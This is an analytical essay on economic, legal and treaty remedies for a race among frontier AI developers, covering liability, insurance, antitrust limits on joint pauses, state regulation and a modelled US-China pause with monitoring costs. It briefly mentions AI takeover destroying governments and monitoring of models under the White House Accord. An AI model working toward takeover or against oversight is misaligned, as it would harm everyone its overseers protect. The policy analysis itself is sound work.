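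Other proposals would narrow liability. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that accept private oversight from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. One version would cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would remain liable for disasters whose damages they can't afford to pay, but many of the smaller cases on which Weil's scheme depends would be removed.

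It also matters whom the law makes liable. In Tsoy's model of a company that sells access to a language model, making the company liable for accidents gives it a direct reason to spend more on safety, but also lowers everyone's profits, which gives them less reason to invest. In one case, the company raises its fees to cover the liability, and spending on safety stays the same.

### Compulsory insurance

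Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer, or investors with enough capital, agreed to back it. The developer would pay for the risk before any accident, and someone more cautious than the developer would have to agree to the deployment.

Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer will pay for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs this moral hazard against what insurers do to limit their losses, such as inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Its author, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects the benefits to be greatest for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because the market does little to discourage those.

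But insurers compete too, and Trout notes that some have charged too little for risks in order to win business. A race between AI developers could then lead to a race between their insurers. Trout therefore recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a few major developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. This would remove the competition between insurers, but a trillion-dollar loss might still exceed the combined money of all the mutual's members.

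Nuclear liability law offers a precedent. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers alone strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Weil rejects this model. The American law on nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, leaves the public to bear losses above the cap. Weil thinks that may be tolerable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI systems, which nobody knows how to make safe at every level of capability.

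The dispute is partly about appearances, since a company's assets cap even unlimited liability in practice. For the developer worth $50 billion, an insured cap of $200 billion would quadruple the loss that somebody has a financial reason to prevent, but it would still leave out four fifths of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address the rest, and a government could combine them with the insurance.

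*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats strict liability and compulsory insurance as two ways to make companies that deploy AI bear risks they would otherwise pass to others. It predicts that companies with enough capital to absorb a large claim will gain an advantage. Smaller developers might have to leave the market, which could make a race less intense but would also reduce competition in everything else.

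### The part of the race that courts can't reach

Liability covers the harm a developer's own system does, but a developer can also do harm by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by releasing a system too soon. If that system causes an accident, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore wants other policies, including international agreements, to deal with the race.

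In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would still be 33% if each lab took into account the danger it creates for the other two. Liability to everyone else would slow the labs further. By a rough extension of the same calculation, if a catastrophe cost outsiders ten times the three labs' combined value, a lab that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would slow to about the common pace, where the risk is 6%. Liability could therefore, in principle, offset the incentive to race without reducing the prize. But the lab would owe more than $6 trillion and could not pay, because a catastrophe in the model destroys the labs too.

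## Property rights, bargaining and antitrust law

A government can tax harm and a court can award damages for it, but in 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved can sometimes settle the matter themselves. If the law makes clear who holds which right, and making and enforcing a bargain costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right.

Steve's filter on the polluted lake shows why. Leaving it off is worth $299 a month to Steve and costs the other owners $999. If they have a right to clean water, he would have to pay them at least $999 for permission, so he runs the filter. If he has a right to pollute, they can pay him anything between $299 and $999 to run it. The filter runs in both cases, and the right determines only who pays. If the filter cost $1,500 a month, it would stay off in both cases, because Steve would save more than the others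 lost.

### Who could bargain over an AI race

With a thousand owners, bargaining is no longer free. If Steve has the right to pollute, paying him to filter is a public good for the other 999, and each would rather let the rest pay. If every owner can veto pollution, Steve runs the $300 filter without any bargaining, since he can't afford to buy everyone's permission. But if the filter cost $1,500, a single owner could hold out for most of the gain from letting Steve pollute, and so block the deal. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly and concluded that it then matters a great deal who gets the right. On this lake, a right to clean water works better than a right to pollute.

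*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a LessWrong post by an economist who usually favours free markets, applies this reasoning to larger and larger harms. A noisy bakery can settle with its neighbours, perhaps by giving them free bread. It can't negotiate with a whole city over smoke, but a city government can act for the residents. The danger from advanced AI extends to everyone on Earth, and no government can act for all of them.

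Both of Coase's conditions fail there. Billions of people can't negotiate with the developers, and people not yet born can't bargain at all. The rights are also unclear, because no law settles whether a company may expose everybody to a small chance of death. A commenter on the post adds that even clear rights might not last, since an AI takeover could destroy the governments that enforce them.

Who held the right to decide how fast development goes would matter even if bargaining cost nothing. Someone with $50,000 can't pay more than that to avoid a one-in-ten risk of dying, but might turn down $10 million to take the same risk. The public would therefore get much less safety if it had to pay developers to slow down than if developers needed its permission to go fast. Paying developers to slow down would also attract new ones who wanted the money.

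A bargain among the developers looks easier. In Gan's model, each of the three labs hopes to earn $200 billion. After adjusting for delay and the risk of catastrophe, that is worth about $48 billion to each lab if they race and about $158 billion under the common rule. An agreement would therefore be worth about $330 billion to the three together, which should cover substantial negotiating and monitoring costs. However, the agreement would protect the rest of the world only as far as the labs' own interests required.

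### Giving one party the right to go first

Property rights can also prevent a race from starting. In 1968 the economist Yoram Barzel showed that rivals innovate too early when the first to innovate takes everything. Suppose an invention costs $100 million, the inventor collects all its benefits, which grow by 5% a year, and the interest rate is 10%. A sole owner should wait until the benefits reach $10 million a year. Until then, a year's delay saves $10 million in interest and loses less than that in benefits. At that point the invention is worth $200 million, for a profit of $100 million.

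Rivals can't wait that long, because each has a reason to invent slightly before the others as long as any profit remains. One of them therefore invents when the benefits are only $5 million a year, about 14 years too early. At that point the invention is worth exactly what it costs, so the race has eliminated the whole profit.

In 1977 the legal scholar Edmund Kitch proposed broad patents, granted early, as a solution. The owner of such a patent could develop the invention without hurrying and coordinate the work of others. Kitch compared patents to mining claims in the American West, where a prospector could dig at a sensible pace because nobody else was allowed to dig on his claim.

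In Gan's model, a single lab with an exclusive right would move much more slowly, at the pace of the common rule, because it would have no rivals to beat and would itself bear all the danger to the industry.

Nobody can claim exclusive rights to advanced AI, so the property right would have to take another form. Governments could combine the leading labs' work in a single joint project, or the labs could merge. In the model, a merger that left two labs would lower the risk only from 75% to 53%.

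A lab could also promise to stop competing if a rival gets close to winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A lab gives up little by making such a promise if it also decides which rivals deserve help. Developers who think they are unusually careful, as in Tan's model, will seldom find a rival that deserves it. The promise also makes being ahead more valuable, since the leader gains its rivals' help, so it may intensify the race to get there. Mining claims have the same weakness, because people race to stake them. A government could avoid that race by auctioning the right or choosing the holder itself, and labs might stand aside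 more readily if they kept a share of the proceeds.

Monopoly causes losses of its own. Suppose a hundred customers value an AI service at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, and it costs $20 to supply each of them. Competing firms would charge $20 and serve 80 people. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $60 and serving 40. The other 40 would go without the service even though they value it at more than $20, and a quarter of its potential net benefit would be lost.

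Regulators can limit prices, as they do for electricity, but they would find it harder to limit the power of an organization that alone had the most capable AI. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, but concedes that they might become too powerful or even try to take over. An exclusive right also applies only in the country that grants it. A single American project would still have Chinese rivals, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

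### Taking away the reward for being first

The opposite remedy is to make exclusivity impossible. Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. All the labs would then advance together, so nobody could win the prize by being faster.

Publication also changes how a lab weighs danger against speed. Suppose one of three labs does enough extra research to finish a month sooner on its own. It bears a third of the danger this adds, whether or not it publishes. If it keeps its findings private, it gains a full month, but if it publishes them, the shared work moves forward by only a third of a month. Publishing therefore cuts the benefit to a third, matching the lab's share of the danger, so the lab slows to the common pace. The risk is then 6%, compared with 12% if labs keep their findings private but a lottery awards the prize.

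Requiring labs to share every result works by removing the incentive that patents are meant to provide. In the model, the labs lose nothing from this because research has no separate cost. Real research is expensive, so labs under this rule might do less of it than would be best for them jointly.

Gan gives several reasons why real publication falls short of this ideal. Labs publish with a delay, which brings back part of the contest. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. Labs also keep some research private. A lab that reads everyone else's findings and withholds its own best one gets ahead, and an inspector would have trouble proving that it had done so. Foreign rivals can also read published findings. In Weil's example of a model that Meta publishes, openness speeds up the race by helping Chinese labs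 catch up. Criminals can use what labs publish as well, a danger that Gan's model leaves out.

Sharing the reward is a milder way to reduce it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Companies might agree to this early, when each thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

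The clause was mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, and its effect on a race depends on who gets the money. If the winner in Gan's model gave half of its $300 billion prize to charity, winning would still be worth $150 billion more than losing, and the risk of catastrophe would be roughly 60%. If the winner split the same sum between its two rivals, the difference would fall to $75 billion and the risk to about a third. Like a tax on the prize, the clause works only if someone can make the winner pay. Sharing profits with rivals also creates a problem under antitrust law, because cartels share profits too.

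### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Economists' usual remedies conflict here. Coase's argument favours letting the parties make a deal, while the theory of monopoly is a reason to forbid deals between competitors. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains how American law treats this conflict. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

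A court might still agree to weigh the benefits of a pause, but it may not count safety as one of them. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by describing a race to the bottom, in which price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence without asking whether the engineers were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to a safety defence when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market.

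The way labs arrange a pause affects both its legal risk and its effectiveness. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and others should stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, Felstead sees little legal risk, but also little effect. A formal agreement would be more effective and much riskier. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, although one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. The commitments, inspections and penalties needed to enforce a pause are also the best evidence that the labs had an agreement. If a court found the agreement illegal, it would not enforce it, so a lab could break it freely.

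### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for a joint slowdown, and that this agreement makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

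Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of a binding deal. It is also unclear how much subscribers would lose. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers, who would wait longer for better models but get more use of existing ones. Gan cautions that this doesn't prove they would be better off, because the model leaves out prices. Subscribers would also benefit from the added safety.

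Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

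Both may be right, because safety standards carry less legal risk than an agreement on speed. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But companies may not use that room. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), gives fear of antitrust trouble as a reason labs might avoid even clearly beneficial joint testing.

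The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department comments on a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. A third preferred direct regulation of AI developers.

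Guidance would be useful for joint testing, but it wouldn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, because it describes only what federal agencies intend to do. Felstead notes that private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so a company's lawyers might advise against a pause even if federal officials approved of it.

### Does a safety agreement protect the leaders?

Others suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company has an obvious interest in a rule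 that keeps everyone where they are.

An agreement's terms are better evidence than the companies' motives of whether it is a cartel or an escape from a trap, because the companies gain either way. An agreement would be a poor way to overcharge customers if it limited only research on the most capable models, left prices alone, let in outside inspectors and ended once the models passed agreed tests. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in many startups, makes a similar distinction in *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026). It supports legal protection for shared safety evaluations but wants the exchange of innovation plans to remain highly suspect.

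Newcomers are the hardest part of an agreement to slow down. If the agreement leaves them out, a careless newcomer can overtake the labs that slowed down. If it binds them from the start, they may never catch up. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability would let them compete until their systems became dangerous, but a private contract can't bind newcomers who haven't signed it.

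Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June he saw no sign that such a law was coming. By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had proposed legislation with limits on speed. That legislation would remove American labs' need for a private agreement, but their foreign rivals could ignore it.

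## Treaties, common rules and regulators who also compete

Every remedy so far needs an authority that all the competitors must obey. The fish farmers need a King of the Lake, and a victim of a careless lab needs a court with jurisdiction over the lab. But governments also compete with one another for business, tax revenue and military power. The authority that is supposed to end a trap may therefore be in one itself, and may refuse to apply a remedy even if it understands it. This is the most serious objection to the remedy claim.

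### Do governments race to the bottom?

Alexander describes states that lure companies with low taxes and few regulations. A government that refuses to do this loses jobs and revenue, and eventually loses power to one that will.

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, and separately John Wilson, turned the tax half of this story into a theory in 1986. Suppose a state taxes $10 billion worth of factories at 10%. If it raised the rate to 11% and no factory moved, it would collect another $100 million. But if $800 million worth of factories leave for states that still charge 10%, it collects only $12 million more, while the other states gain $80 million. It has no reason to count their gain, so it keeps its tax lower than it would if all the states moved together. (Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had argued in 1980 that this is a good thing if governments would otherwise tax too much.)

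The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that people often assume races to the bottom in environmental regulation without showing that they happen. Suppose two states compete for a plant that would be worth $12 million a year to either of them. Its smoke would do $10 million of harm, and a $4 million filter would prevent all of it. A state that tolerates the smoke can offer the owner up to $2 million in tax breaks before the deal leaves it worse off. A state that requires the filter can pay for it and still offer up to $8 million. The cleaner state wins, so competition gives money to the company but leaves the air clean. Standards can even rise. The political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict rules on car exhaust spread because manufacturers already had to meet them to sell in that huge market.

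The argument fails if the harm falls on people outside the state. If the wind carries nine tenths of the smoke over the border, tolerating the smoke costs the state only $1 million. The state can then offer $11 million without the filter and $8 million with it, so the dirtier bid wins. Revesz accepted that cross-border pollution is a separate and better reason for national rules. The danger from advanced AI crosses every border. The United States would get much of the money and power from an American lead, but Americans are only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would affect.

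There is some evidence that governments think this way about AI. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and warn that trying to be first could weaken safety regulation. But they also judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Revesz's complaint applies here too, and one government may be lowering its standards to beat an opponent whose intentions it has assumed.

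A government that regulates alone can also make things worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader's companies safer but increases the danger to the world. This is because the ceiling slows those companies most near the end of the takeoff period, when systems are very capable and a less careful follower can catch up.

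### Why treaties are seldom both wide and deep

No one can force a country to sign a treaty, and a country that has signed can usually leave. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose that each of ten countries can make a cut in pollution that is worth $1 billion to every country, including itself. If each cut costs $2.5 billion, a treaty among three countries leaves each member $0.5 billion better off. No member wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. But a fourth country would stay out, because it gets $3 billion without cutting and would net only $1.5 billion by joining. If each cut costs $9.5 billion, the treaty is worthwhile only with all ten members, so each of them stays.

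| Cost of each cut | Countries that join | Gain to all ten together | Gain if all ten made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 3 | $22.5 billion | $75 billion |
| $9.5 billion | 10 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Everyone joins the treaty only when there is little to gain from it. The same logic applies to the filter pact on the lake, which stops at 301 of the thousand farms.

Negotiators can also get every country to sign by asking for very little. The more a treaty demands, the more a country saves by leaving. The remaining members could punish it by polluting more, but that would hurt them too, so the threat isn't very credible. Barrett concluded that wide membership tends to come with shallow commitments. Nearly every country belongs to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each member choose its own target.

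The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tried to achieve more by setting binding targets for industrialized countries' emissions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but could avoid this by not taking part in that period.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. Every country has joined it. Barrett credits much of this success to its trade measures, which banned members from trading these chemicals with outsiders. Each new member made staying out more costly, which turned the treaty into something like a stag hunt. Members were also willing to enforce the ban, because it stopped production from moving abroad.

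But Montreal also dealt with a much easier problem. The US government estimated that the phase-out would cost Americans about $21 billion and be worth more than $1 trillion to them even if no other country took part, mainly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer. Olson would have called the countries involved a privileged group. Rich countries also paid for much of the switch in poorer ones. So the trade measures probably do more to explain why the last countries joined than why the first ones did, and we can't assume that similar measures would have saved Kyoto.

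William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 to use trade in a similar way against climate change. Members of his "climate club" adopt a common minimum price for carbon and put a small tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Suppose a country saves $2 billion a year by staying out. If it sells $100 billion worth of goods to members, a 3% tariff costs it up to $3 billion, so it should join. If it sells them only $30 billion worth, the tariff costs at most $0.9 billion, and it will stay out. The club therefore needs some large economies at the start. In Nordhaus's simulations, a small tariff was enough to keep a large club with a moderate carbon price stable, while voluntary agreements without penalties collapsed. Members would pay more for imports and might face retaliation.

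### What an AI treaty would need

Judging by these cases, an AI treaty would need a small number of indispensable parties, a way to verify that they comply, a penalty or shared benefit that makes cheating unprofitable, and something for each party to gain by joining.

The number of parties would cause the fewest problems for an AI treaty. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. The gain from joining depends on how dangerous governments think the race is, and a small danger would not be enough to make joining worthwhile in any of the stag-hunt models.

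The benefit could be access to the most advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make. A club of countries could sell them only to its members. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it can't threaten to stop selling them, but it could offer to start again. This would be risky, because in *Agreements Have a Clock* a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

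Verification is the hardest requirement. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when their systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited places. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. This is true of a system's abilities, but chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. Inspectors could count every chip and still miss a better algorithm that lets a small hidden data centre do the work of a large one.

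Inspections may also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who could confirm that a laboratory had stopped working on stronger models might also learn how to build them.

### The rules that exist

Of the recent initiatives, only the September 2026 calls for pacing would limit the speed of AI development, and they are not binding. Company leaders backed Amodei's proposal, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

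On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks that they work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

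On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force behind these deadlines, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission enforces antitrust law, so its chairman wants the companies to agree on standards but also runs an agency that could object if they agreed on how fast to develop AI.

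International statements are even weaker. On November 9, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China wrote in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

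Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it compulsory. The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

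| Measure | Binding | Limits speed | Requires safety effort | Requires disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September calls for pacing | No | Proposes to | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No | Asks for controls and audits | Results can stay private |
| Paris Call | No | No | Asks for some outside testing | Asks for incident alerts |
| Statements after Shenzhen | No | No | Only in general terms | No |
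| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Yes | Incident reports to regulators |
| California and New York laws | Yes | No | Leaves most of it to the company | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois law | Yes | No | Outside audits every year from 2028 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |

The American states have not raced to the bottom here. California is home to most of the leading American developers and regulated them first, and a company gains little by leaving if it still wants to sell there. But these laws cost a large developer very little. A state can more easily require a published document than a year's delay, so the spread of such laws isn't good evidence that states would avoid a race to the bottom over stricter ones.

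### What audits and lone restraint achieve

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a rough idea of how much the missing speed limit would help. The table compares several ways to change a race that starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Change | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the best common rule | 57% |
| Every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power | 54% |
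| A common rule delays every lab by up to 12 months | 47% |
| The best common rule without a deadline | 6% |

When one lab slows down that far, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research on stronger models from 50% to 35%. Slowing down alone therefore achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan also calculates that a joint voluntary pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

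Audits might make labs take more care, though they do not limit speed. If audits persuaded every lab to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety research, the risk would fall by 21 percentage points, slightly more than one lab's near-total restraint achieves. That reduction would be well worth having, but the labs would also raise the share they devote to stronger models from 50% to 75%, because an extra month of head start would be as valuable as before. Under a common rule on speed, devoting the same share to safety research would bring the risk down to 4%.

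The Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so 21 points is what a very successful version might achieve, not a forecast. We also can't tell from the model how well auditors would spot a dangerous system. An auditor who could stop a release would reduce the reward for finishing early, but Gan doesn't mention the Accord giving auditors that power.

### Could an American and Chinese pause last?

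In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Roussel and colleagues quote the reply from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". AEI pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to an American pause without China, but it is weak evidence about a treaty, because a company's plans in the middle of a race don't show what its government would do under inspection.

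*Agreements Have a Clock* examines that case with a small game. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if the other finds out and starts racing again. If the chance of timely detection is d, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − d) + d = 3.2 − 2.2d

This is no more than 2.5 if d is at least 32%, so inspectors can miss some cheats, as long as they catch the others in time to respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster, and inspectors have to search harder for the same chance of finding it in time. The table shows what enough monitoring would cost each country if the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race.

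| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but the direction matters. A treaty that let both sides keep building data centres would become harder to enforce each year, which is a strong reason to limit chips as well as research. Secret capabilities would further shorten the time to respond. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so the two sides might not agree on when to stop.

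Even with enough monitoring, both countries racing is still an equilibrium, so compliance also depends on each country expecting the other to comply. A 32% chance of detection deters a country only if its leaders weigh the risks as the model assumes, and leaders who cheat anyway go undetected 68% of the time.

The leader can reduce the risk without a treaty. In the same model, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the longest it can manage alone, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months. A treaty therefore adds little in the first year. It matters mainly because both countries could then pause for 24 months, which would lower the risk to 7%.

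These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country safely completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its systems can protect against the follower's. If the follower must get through the same period too, with its own weaker safety research, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%. The leader then has good reason to help the follower with safety research even if they never agree on speed, as long as what it shares doesn't also help the follower build stronger models.
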